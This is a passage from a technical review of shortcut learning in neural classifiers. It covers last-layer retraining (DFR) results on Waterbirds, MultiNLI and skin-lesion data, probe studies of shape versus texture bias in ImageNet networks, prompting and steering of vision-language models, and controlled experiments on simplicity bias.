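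In one of the most striking DFR results, a Waterbirds encoder trained without the two rare groups reached 89.9% after refitting. That is less than two points above the 88.2% of a ResNet-50 that never trained on Waterbirds. The comparison is rough because the two refits used different data, but it weakens the result because it suggests that training with a perfect shortcut mostly preserved a feature the network already had. The grey-background test also can't show where the feature came from, only that the network uses it.

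The MultiNLI results are better evidence that the encoder learns from the task. Pretrained BERT-Base scores 37.4%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three classes. Training on MultiNLI nearly doubled BERT-Base's score, and an encoder trained without the rare groups still reached 73.0% after refitting. Pretraining may have contributed, but training on biased data made the relation between the sentences much easier for a linear layer to classify.

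Without pretraining, BERT-Base did much worse. Izmailov and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI from random weights and got a worst-group accuracy of 26.0%, which DFR raised to only 45.4%. A last layer fitted to detect the negation words reached 94.9%, so the network represented the shortcut almost perfectly but the intended feature poorly. The shortcut may not be the only cause, because the network was also worse at the task overall, with a mean accuracy of 59.1% against 82.3% for the pretrained version. A ResNet-50 image network trained from random weights was not competitive with pretrained networks on Waterbirds or satellite images, but it came closer to them on CelebA.

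Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from random weights on six image data sets. DFR raised accuracy on the examples that contradict the shortcut by 5 to 23 points on all six. The networks with standard training were also trained on the balanced examples, so extra data can't explain the gains. Encoders can evidently learn something about the intended feature from biased data alone. But on Waterbirds, accuracy after DFR was only 73.3%, far below what pretrained encoders achieve.

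Last-layer retraining evidence is even harder to interpret for newer pretrained models. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) froze the image encoders of CLIP and the more recent SigLIP 2, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and fitted only a last layer to each. One of their two tasks was to classify the gender of people cut out of photographs and pasted into new scenes, with women mostly in kitchens and men mostly on construction sites. In both tasks, the background matched the label in 95% of the training images.

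| Task and encoder | Worst group, last layer fitted on biased data | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 61.6% | 89.1% | 91.3% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP 2 | 67.4% | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Gender, CLIP | 23.4% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| Gender, SigLIP 2 | 32.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |

The Waterbirds rows are much like the results for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, even though these encoders were never trained on it. So the whole pattern can arise in the last layer, without the encoder learning anything from the biased data.

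The gender task shows that DFR can recover the intended feature poorly even from a strong pretrained encoder. DFR more than doubled worst-group accuracy, but only to about 70%. Zaazou and Thomas also retrained the encoders on composites, so that the same object gave nearly the same output on any background. A last layer fitted to biased data then reached about 76% worst-group accuracy with either encoder. The pictures therefore contained more information about the intended feature than DFR could recover from the original encoders.

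### Shortcuts that survive retraining

Wang and Lu's finding that the background keeps some influence after DFR has a parallel in medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In the training data, 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a coloured patch on the patient's skin. They pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for the held-out and test data.

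| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch by 21 points, but lowered it by almost 17 points on benign lesions without a patch, which became the new worst group. Worst-group accuracy therefore rose by only 13 points. The patch still affects the retrained classifier, which is 18 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without one.

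Le and colleagues take this as a failure to remove the shortcut, but some of it may have other causes. The training set has more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set has equal numbers. That change alone would make the retrained network answer "malignant" more often, which raises accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on benign ones. The original network was also equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a pasted patch, but it should have done worse on those with a patch if it treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Pasted patches may not resemble real ones closely enough to trigger the shortcut. If pasting leaves visible traces, the balanced set contains a new shortcut, because only malignant images have those traces, and this could explain the 98.6%.

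Le and colleagues also examined individual neurons, the single entries in the encoder's output. DFR set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the neurons that kept large weights responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images with one. Le and colleagues suggest that either logistic regression had selected the wrong neurons or the encoder had not learned the lesion well enough. They caution that the heat maps they used to inspect the neurons may be inaccurate.

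Retraining the last layer can isolate the intended feature even when individual neurons respond to both features, but only if the two contributions add. For example, if one neuron's activation equals bird plus background and another's equals bird minus background, their sum is twice the bird. The contributions don't add if a neuron stops responding to a lesion as soon as a patch appears in the image.

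How closely the contributions of object and background add depends on the encoder. Zaazou and Thomas made 300,000 composite images and compared the encoder's output for each with the sum of its outputs for the object and the background alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 for a comparable network trained to classify ImageNet. These scores are hard to judge in absolute terms because CLIP-like encoders give broadly similar outputs for all natural images, but they suggest that the additivity seen in one Waterbirds network may not hold equally well in others.

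### Features lost before the last layer

Chew and Wang trace much of the mixing to global average pooling. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of activations for each channel, with one activation per region of the image. Pooling averages each grid into one number, and these numbers are the encoder's output. They studied this step using images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. The photograph determines the label, and the digit is the shortcut. Individual positions in a grid mostly responded to one half or the other, but the averages responded to both.

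Deep attention reweighting (DAR) replaces the plain average over positions with a weighted one. A small attention module calculates each position's weight from the activations, so positions that contain the shortcut can get little weight. The module and the last layer train together on a balanced set of 1,000 images, while the rest of the network stays frozen.

Reliance on the photograph and on the digit was measured by swapping each for one from another image and recording how much the network's output changed. The photograph's share of the total change was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. It was 95.6% for a network trained on images where the digit didn't predict the label, so DFR removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit, while DAR removed nearly all of it.

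The accuracy gains over DFR were smaller. The table shows accuracy on examples that contradict the shortcut, for the ResNet-18s trained from random weights. SpuCo-Animals and Spawrious contain images of animals on backgrounds that predict the label.

| Data set | Standard training | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph | 67.5% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
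| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo-Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR needs the shortcut and the intended feature to be in at least partly different places. It did no better than DFR when the shortcut was a digit's colour and the intended feature was the digit's shape.

In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) fitted a new last layer to activations from all layers of the network, selecting the most useful features with a penalty that removes whole features at a time. Compared with DFR, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and Kirichenko and colleagues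 had already reached 88.3% on CelebA with the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from late layers, so these networks don't seem to discard much useful information early on.

Both methods can recover information that DFR misses, but they do so by adding a path that the original network lacks. A ResNet averages over positions before its last layer, so the original last layer receives only the averages, even if the grids clearly separate the photograph from the digit.

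### What a linear readout establishes

A successful refit shows that the encoder had not lost the intended feature. This holds wherever the feature came from, and even if the new last layer still gives the shortcut some weight.

Successful last-layer retraining shows that the intended feature can be read out from the encoder's output, which is a weaker claim than that the network had the feature ready for use. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet supports a readout for waterbirds with 88.2% worst-group accuracy, although nobody trained it to separate waterbirds from landbirds. An encoder can also support readouts for competing features. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to predict the background from the features of a network trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 91.4%, about the same as deep feature reweighting (DFR) achieves for the bird. DFR finds the readout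 for the bird because people chose held-out images in which the background doesn't predict the label, not because anything in the encoder's output marks the bird as the intended feature.

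## Evidence from probes: shape information in texture-biased networks

Last-layer retraining tests only the encoder's output, but researchers can fit a probe to any layer and so find where in a network a feature is easy to read and where it becomes harder. In the best-studied example, ImageNet-trained networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Shape is the intended feature and texture the shortcut, although the division is less clear than on Waterbirds, because an elephant's wrinkled grey skin is part of the animal in a way that the water around a duck is not. Nothing in ImageNet's labels favours shape over texture.

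### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50. They first tested them on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people, but perhaps only because these images look so unlike photographs. To avoid this problem, the researchers made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

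They made the images by style transfer. The algorithm adjusts an image until its layout produces the same response in a trained network as the layout of the cat photograph, and the correlations between the network's channels match those for the elephant skin. They made 1,280 images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 classes. In 1,200 of the images, the shape and texture belong to different classes. They used only source photographs that all four of their test networks classified correctly.

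Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. The formula leaves out answers that match neither cue, so a network with a shape bias of 22% named the shape in fewer than 22% of the images.

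CNNs can learn to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which left the shapes mostly intact but made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, had a shape bias of 81%.

### Probes for shape and texture

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether texture-biased networks still represent shape. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ran the cue-conflict images through them and saved the activations of several layers. For each layer, they trained one linear probe to predict the shape's class and another to predict the texture's class. With 16 classes, chance accuracy is 6.25%. Texture is almost useless for predicting shape in these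 images, so they work much like a balanced set.

The table compares the probes' results with the networks' own classifications. The probes take the output of the last convolutional layer as input. This output is unpooled in ResNet-50, while in AlexNet it has passed through a pooling step that keeps the spatial grid.

| Network | Own answer matches shape | Own answer matches texture | Shape probe | Texture probe |
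|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3% | 32.1% | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 15.7% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 80.9% |

ResNet-50's classification matched the shape in fewer than one in six images, but a linear probe identified the shape from the network's activations in two out of three. In AlexNet, probes decoded shape more accurately than texture, although the network's classifications matched texture more often than shape.

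Texture bias doesn't explain the whole gap between the probes' predictions and the networks'. AlexNet's prediction matched neither the shape nor the texture in almost half of the images, and ResNet-50's matched neither in 39%. The probes were trained on 716 cue-conflict images and the networks on none, so the probes had an advantage on these unusual images whether they were decoding shape or texture.

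The shape probe may also have had an easier test than the texture probe. For each split of the data, Hermann and colleagues held out some object photographs and some texture photographs, and 40% of the images went into the test set. Holding out one of the ten objects and one of the three textures in each class, and testing on every image that contains either, would produce that share. If they did this, about three quarters of the test images showed an object photograph that the shape probe had already seen with another texture, while most had a texture photograph that was new to the texture probe. The shape probe could then have succeeded partly by recognising particular outlines. That would still require activations that preserve information about the outline when the texture changes, but this possibility makes the shape probe's 77.9%, against the texture probe's 65.6%, weak evidence that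 AlexNet represents shape better than texture.

### The fall in shape decoding near the output

Shape became harder to decode after the last convolutional layer. In AlexNet, the shape probe's accuracy fell across the two fully connected layers that follow, while the texture probe's rose. In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell when the network averaged its activations over spatial positions. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the layers responsible for classification remove shape information.

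Global average pooling offers a simple explanation for ResNet-50, since it reduces about 100,000 activations to 2,048 averages. An average can indicate that an image contains ears and a tail, but not where they are relative to each other. A patch of fur gives much the same average wherever it is. Pooling therefore removes more information about shape than about texture, and the 66.2% comes from the layer before pooling, which the network's last layer does not read directly.

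AlexNet's fully connected layers could in principle preserve the spatial arrangement of features, since they receive each position separately. If a linear probe for shape becomes less accurate at these layers, they may be discarding shape or storing it in a form that is harder to decode linearly.

Another experiment by Hermann and colleagues suggests that these late layers are not to blame for the texture bias. They fitted a linear classifier directly to the last convolutional layer of a separately trained AlexNet, bypassing the fully connected layers, and used ordinary ImageNet photographs and labels. Its answers matched the shape in 18.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 36.5%, compared with 17.5% and 41.2% when they retrained the fully connected layers instead. A linear readout of shape very likely existed in that layer, as it did in the AlexNet they probed, but training on ordinary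 photographs didn't produce it, because nothing in those photographs favors shape over texture.

Texture can also dominate a representation from which a probe can read shape. In the layer before ResNet-50's last, the five images with activations most similar to a cue-conflict image's shared its texture but not its shape in 60.5% of cases, and its shape but not its texture in 4.3%. This comparison left out images made from the same source photographs. Distance depends on every direction in which the activations vary, and most on the directions where they vary most. A probe can give no weight to the large texture differences and a lot of weight to a few small shape differences.

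### Estimating how many units encode shape

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, measured shape without relying on class labels. They repainted photographs with five textures and formed two kinds of pairs. In a shape pair, the same photograph appears in two textures. In a texture pair, photographs of two different classes share one texture. A unit (one channel of a layer) that tracks the outline should respond similarly to both members of a shape pair, so they computed each unit's correlation across many pairs:

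ρᵢ = Cov(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) / √(Var(zᵢᵃ) Var(zᵢᵇ))

Here zᵢᵃ and zᵢᵇ are the activations of unit i for the two images, and ρᵢ is their correlation. If the activations are normally distributed, their mutual information is at least −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²), so a higher correlation means the unit keeps more of what the images have in common. The researchers summed the correlations for shape pairs and for texture pairs, then converted the two sums and a baseline into shares of the layer's units.

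For ResNet-50's last convolutional stage, this gave 349 shape units and 692 texture units out of 2,048. Training on Stylized-ImageNet changed the estimates to 536 shape units and 477 texture units. These figures are estimated shares, not counts of identified units. The method assigned 276 shape units even to BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 that processes only 9-by-9-pixel patches and so can't detect a whole outline. Much of the 349 may therefore reflect short edges that survive repainting.

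The second method trains a small readout on a frozen layer to mark which pixels belong to an object. In a harder version, the readout also has to predict the object's class at each pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. The table gives results for each stage of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

| Stage | Shape units | Texture units | Silhouette score | Silhouette and class score |
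|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 70.6 | 50.9 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that the last few layers hold most of the shape information. The share of shape units rises only modestly from stage 4 to stage 5, but stage 5 has twice as many units, so the estimated number of shape units more than doubles. The silhouette score stops improving at stage 4, and stage 5 mainly adds the link between a region and its class. Scores from early stages need careful interpretation because even an untrained ResNet-50 has a silhouette score of 48.0.

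Most of the shape information appears early in training. After 10 of 90 passes through ImageNet, a larger readout reached 97% of its final silhouette score and 88% of its final score for silhouette and class. The estimated number of shape units kept rising for longer, while the number of texture units fell.

This is compatible with the finding that shape information fades toward the output, because Islam's comparison ends at stage 5, and the decline in ResNet-50 begins after that. Hermann's probes detected less shape information after pooling than just before it. The network may build up shape information through its convolutional layers and then lose some of it before the output.

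The two studies disagree more clearly about texture. The share of units that encode texture falls from stage to stage in ResNet-50, whereas probe accuracy for texture rises through AlexNet's convolutional layers. The studies used different networks and also measured different things. Islam's texture pairs measure how strongly units react to any surface pattern, and early layers react to little else. Hermann's texture probe predicts an object class, such as elephant, from the pattern. A later layer can therefore have fewer units that encode texture and still make the texture's class easier to decode.

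Islam also uses "shape" to mean the silhouette, while Hermann uses it to mean the object's class as shown by all its contours, including those inside the outline. A network can represent an object's silhouette without representing its class in this way. On repainted photographs, the ImageNet-trained network scored 45.7 for silhouettes but only 8.5 when the readout also had to name the class. Even the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet scored only 60.3 and 26.4, respectively.

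### Retraining the last layer on stylized images

If shape is so easy to decode, a texture-biased network should be able to classify by shape with only a new last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, trained a new last layer for it on Stylized-ImageNet, and compared the resulting network with networks that other researchers had trained in full.

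| Encoder trained on | Last layer trained on | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Both | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

Retraining only the last layer on stylized images raised shape bias by less than 13 points, compared with 60 points for full training on them. The retrained layer also lowered accuracy by 11 points on ordinary photographs, where texture helps identify the class. On Waterbirds, by contrast, retraining the last layer worked about as well as full training with group DRO.

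The gain is small partly because the new layer receives the pooled numbers, which have lost some of the shape information, while the 66.2% for shape came from the full grid. A shortage of data can't explain it, because Stylized-ImageNet has about 1.2 million images.

The new layer also had a much harder task. The probes had to distinguish only 16 broad classes, such as bottle and bicycle, while ImageNet has 1,000, including many dog breeds with similar outlines. An encoder may represent shape well enough to separate the 16 classes but not the 1,000. Geirhos and colleagues found that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 included the right class among its top five guesses for only 16.4% of stylized images, compared with 79.0% for a network trained on stylized images. The 16.4% was measured with the original last layer, so it understates how much usable information the encoder provides, but it suggests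 how much accuracy the network lost without texture.

The training images also matter. The probes were trained on cue-conflict images, where elephant skin appears on cats and bottles and is therefore an unreliable cue. Stylized-ImageNet replaces natural textures with brushwork, so a last layer trained on it learns to classify images without elephant skin. But none of its training images show elephant skin on the wrong animal, so training doesn't directly push the weight on that texture to zero, and the texture then appears in the cue-conflict test. The balanced Waterbirds set, by contrast, includes the misleading combinations of bird and background.

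Training every layer on both collections produced a shape bias of 34.7% (bottom row of the table), only four points more than retraining the last layer on the same mixture. The frozen encoder is therefore not the only obstacle to a higher shape bias. As long as the training data include ordinary photographs, texture still predicts the label and the network still relies on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues find further evidence for the role of the last layer in Shape-ResNet, which Geirhos and colleagues trained on both collections and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its shape bias is only 20.5%, yet an object detector built on it located objects better than one built on an ordinary ResNet-50 (75.1 against 70.7 on the standard score). They infer that its encoder represents shape well and its last layer favours texture. Islam's measurements support this only weakly. Shape-ResNet had slightly more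 estimated shape units than the ordinary network (376 against 349), but its silhouette score on ordinary photographs was two points lower.

### Disputes over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether the cue-conflict test measures a preference for texture, and they make three objections. The transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline. They cover the background as well as the object, which gives a network that adds up local evidence more texture to count. The people in the original study answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

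They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global or local shape. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces with a filter that preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
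|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that older CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Their comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because the smoothing meant to remove texture is weaker than the shuffling meant to remove shape. In their own check with nearly identical settings, smoothing left about half of the measured texture, while the finer shuffle left less than a fifth of the measured shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges. What they call local shape overlaps with what Geirhos and colleagues call texture, a category that includes a picture filled with bottles. The results do show that a ResNet-50 can recognise most objects when texture is weakened, so it must use other cues, but they don't show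 which cue the network follows when two conflict.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both the cue-conflict images and the shape-bias formula. People who tried to name the textures in the images often disagreed. In an earlier test by Geirhos and colleagues, which Hermann and colleagues reanalysed, people told to classify by texture were right only 14.2% of the time. The formula also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue, so a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%.

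Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shapes and textures in separate images. It scores each image as one divided by the correct label's rank among all the network's labels, so first place scores 1 and second place scores ½. Shape sensitivity is the average score over shape images, and texture sensitivity is the average over texture images. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.49 by this measure, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images.

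That figure is compatible with the earlier one, because REFINED-BIAS measures what a network can recognise from each cue alone, not which cue it follows when they conflict. The bird classifier in the two-cue example would be right 90% of the time given only the bird and 95% given only the background. Its preference would look almost even on such a measure, although the background decides every conflict. A network could likewise recognise objects well from shape alone and still follow texture in a conflict, which is the kind of gap the probes suggested.

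In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks recognize how an object's parts fit together. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both images correctly, which would happen by chance in about 1% of pairs. Training on stylized images greatly raised shape bias but hardly changed this score. Shape bias can evidently rise because a network relies less on texture, even if it gets no better at recognizing whole shapes. The 81.4% for full training is therefore a doubtful target for last-layer retraining.

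Newer encoders do much better on these tests. On the anagrams, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while one of the same size trained to match images with captions (SigLIP) scored 77.8%, despite similar ImageNet accuracy. The top scorers were SigLIP 2, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. Kim and colleagues likewise found a preference for shape in DINOv2 and in an open version of CLIP. Even ResNet-50 can learn to favour shape from ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues raised its shape bias to 62.2% by adding blur, noise and colour changes, cropping less aggressively and training for longer, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

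### Changing the cue with a prompt

Vision-language models (VLMs) pass an image encoder's output to a language model, so a user can ask for a particular cue in words. If the answer switches from texture to shape when only the question changes, and the image and weights stay the same, then information about both cues must have reached the language model in a form it can use. A probe can't show that the model can use the information.

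Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave cue-conflict images to a range of vision-language models. With a neutral multiple-choice question, shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, well above ResNet-50 and well below people. Changing the prompt moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it named either the shape or the texture. The researchers searched for prompts on the test images, so the range shows what is possible rather than what a user should expect. Instructions also have a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape.

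The researchers could inspect the probabilities in three models, which assigned nearly all the probability to a single answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model suppresses one.

These models are now old, but Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 on seven other cue conflicts, though not on texture against shape. They also trained linear probes on every layer to identify the class shown by each cue. Where prompts failed, they tried steering tokens, 32 learned vectors added to the image patches inside the frozen encoder. The table gives the best probe accuracy in any model, and how often Qwen3.5-9B followed the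 requested cue when its answer matched one of the cues.

| Conflict | Best probe accuracy | With prompts | With steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right half | 96–99% | 100%, 100% | 98.5%, 100% |
| Object or overlaid text | 96–99% | 96.5%, 98.5% | 99.6%, 97.7% |
| Foreground or background picture | 86% | 68.4%, 63.2% | 99.3%, 97.3% |
| Coarse or fine detail | 72% | 63.1%, 58.2% | 99.3%, 87.4% |
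| Red, green or blue channel | 49% | 33.0%, 48.8%, 29.0% | 44.7%, 86.2%, 29.7% |

Prompts worked almost perfectly for the cues that probes could decode almost perfectly, and poorly for the rest. This is only a correlation across a few conflicts, but it suggests that decodability limits what a language model can select when prompted. The steering tokens are consistent with this limit because they take part in the encoder's processing and can change what information it makes available.

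Models could fail to use a cue even when it was highly decodable. In another test, they were given five examples in which the overlaid text always gave the right answer. When asked to explain the pattern, they identified the text rule 74–100% of the time. But when classifying a new image after such examples, they chose the answer given by the text only 3–35% of the time.

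## Controlled experiments and theory on when the intended feature is learned

Researchers use artificial data to study why a network learns one feature and neglects another, because they can set how well each feature predicts the label and how hard it is to compute. Ordinary photographs can't be used to answer this question, since nobody controls how well shape and texture predict the labels in a dataset like ImageNet. In some experiments with artificial data, networks failed to represent a feature that would have helped them. In others, training made a useful feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network.

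### What training adds and removes

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images that each combined one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained the models to classify one of these three features while the other two varied independently of it, and fitted linear probes before and after training.

Before training, when the weights were still random, a probe could decode colour perfectly from both networks. Shape was harder to decode and texture hardest. Another set of images showed large letters, each made up of copies of a small letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the large letter and the small letter each with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

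Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy. Researchers therefore have to compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on an untrained one before concluding that a feature was learned in training.

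Hermann and Lampinen then tested pairs of features that each predicted the label perfectly, shape and colour in one data set and shape and texture in another. Colour was always much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture, which is the same order as in the untrained networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the less decodable feature in each pair was harder to decode after training than before.

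By contrast, when only one feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks always enhanced it, even when another feature matched it in up to 90% of images. They generally preserved or suppressed the less reliable feature, and enhanced it slightly only when the match reached 90%.

### An easy cue that suppresses a better one

In each of these image experiments, at least one feature was perfectly reliable. Hermann and Lampinen also built a task without images in which the harder feature was usually right and the easier one was right less often. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 carried a hard feature that requires computing an exclusive-or (XOR), as in the earlier example of checking whether two numbers differ.

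The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples. The easy feature's reliability varied from 50%, which is no better than chance, to 100%. The researchers trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each feature using test data in which the other feature was uninformative.

When the easy feature was nearly useless, the network relied on the hard one, which shows that it could learn the hard feature from 256 examples. The network shifted towards the easy feature as that feature became more reliable, and at 80% reliability it already preferred the easy feature, although the hard one was right more often.

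If the two features err independently, the formula from the two-cue example gives the best weights as ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the hard feature and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the easy one. The hard feature should therefore decide every conflict, and it would be right in about 69% of them. The network instead followed the worse cue because it was easier to learn, unlike the classifier in the two-cue example, which followed the background because it was the better cue.

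The hidden layers also differed from those in the two-cue example. Probes on the last hidden layer could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't predict the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Nonlinear probes did little better. This is the clearest evidence that a network can lack a useful feature, and replacing the last layer could not have fixed this network.

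Some information about individual inputs did survive. Probes could recover a single input's value with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the list that didn't predict the label. But errors add up when a feature depends on several inputs. If a probe recovers each of two inputs correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, the XOR computed from those two values is correct only 68% of the time.

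Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a similar preference for simple features and called its strongest form extreme simplicity bias. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A simple feature needs one piece. A more complex one might have five alternating bands of positive and negative examples and need four.

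Scrambling a feature, by replacing its values with those from randomly chosen examples, tests whether a network uses it. Scrambling the simple feature reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance. Scrambling all the complex features at once left accuracy almost unchanged, although each of them predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature when noise limited its accuracy to about 95% and the complex features remained perfectly predictive.

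Scrambling inputs and watching the output shows which features a network uses, but not whether the complex features are missing from its hidden layers.

### Stacked images with a near-perfect shortcut

Shah and colleagues also made an image version by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. A zero was always above a car and a one above a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues used such images, known as Dominoes, to look for the neglected feature inside the network.

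In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, on images with two halves. The upper half shows a zero or a one, which is the shortcut and matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. The lower half is the intended feature and always determines the label. It shows a seven or a nine in the easiest data set, a coat or a dress in the next, and a car or a truck in the hardest. The network started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain the results as it might on Waterbirds. The researchers then fitted a new last layer on a balanced set.

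With a 100% match, worst-group accuracy was 0% on all three data sets because the networks followed the digit whenever the two halves conflicted. A new last layer trained on the same encoder could still tell sevens from nines and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but it did much worse on cars and trucks. With a 99% or 95% match, the lower half was highly decodable on all three data sets, with accuracy close to that of a network trained and tested on images without the shortcut.

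These results may be weaker evidence than they seem that networks learn the intended feature even when nothing in the training data requires it, because an encoder that has learned to recognise digits could respond differently to coats and dresses without having learned anything about clothes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this possibility by training networks on the upper digit alone and then fitting a new last layer to classify the lower half of complete images.

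| Lower half | Accuracy with an encoder trained only on the upper digit | Encoder trained on both halves, 100% match | Encoder trained on both halves, 95% or 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or nine | 92.5% | 99% | Better than digit-only |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as digit-only | Better than digit-only |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as digit-only | Better than digit-only |

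When the shortcut was perfect, training on the complete images helped only with sevens and nines. For clothes, the features a network develops for telling zeros from ones are enough to explain the high accuracy. For vehicles, the encoder's accuracy was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. So in two of the three data sets, there is no sign that the network learned anything about the intended feature. When as few as 1% of images contradicted the shortcut, the network learned something about the intended feature in all three.

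Kirichenko and colleagues report a similar experiment with coloured digits, where the intended feature is the digit's shape and the shortcut is its colour. Networks given a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy, even when they started with a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

### Why a blank upper half is a poor test

Testing on Waterbirds images with a plain grey background was enough to show that the network recognised birds. The equivalent test for Dominoes is to black out the upper half of each image, but this can miss a feature that the network represents and even uses.

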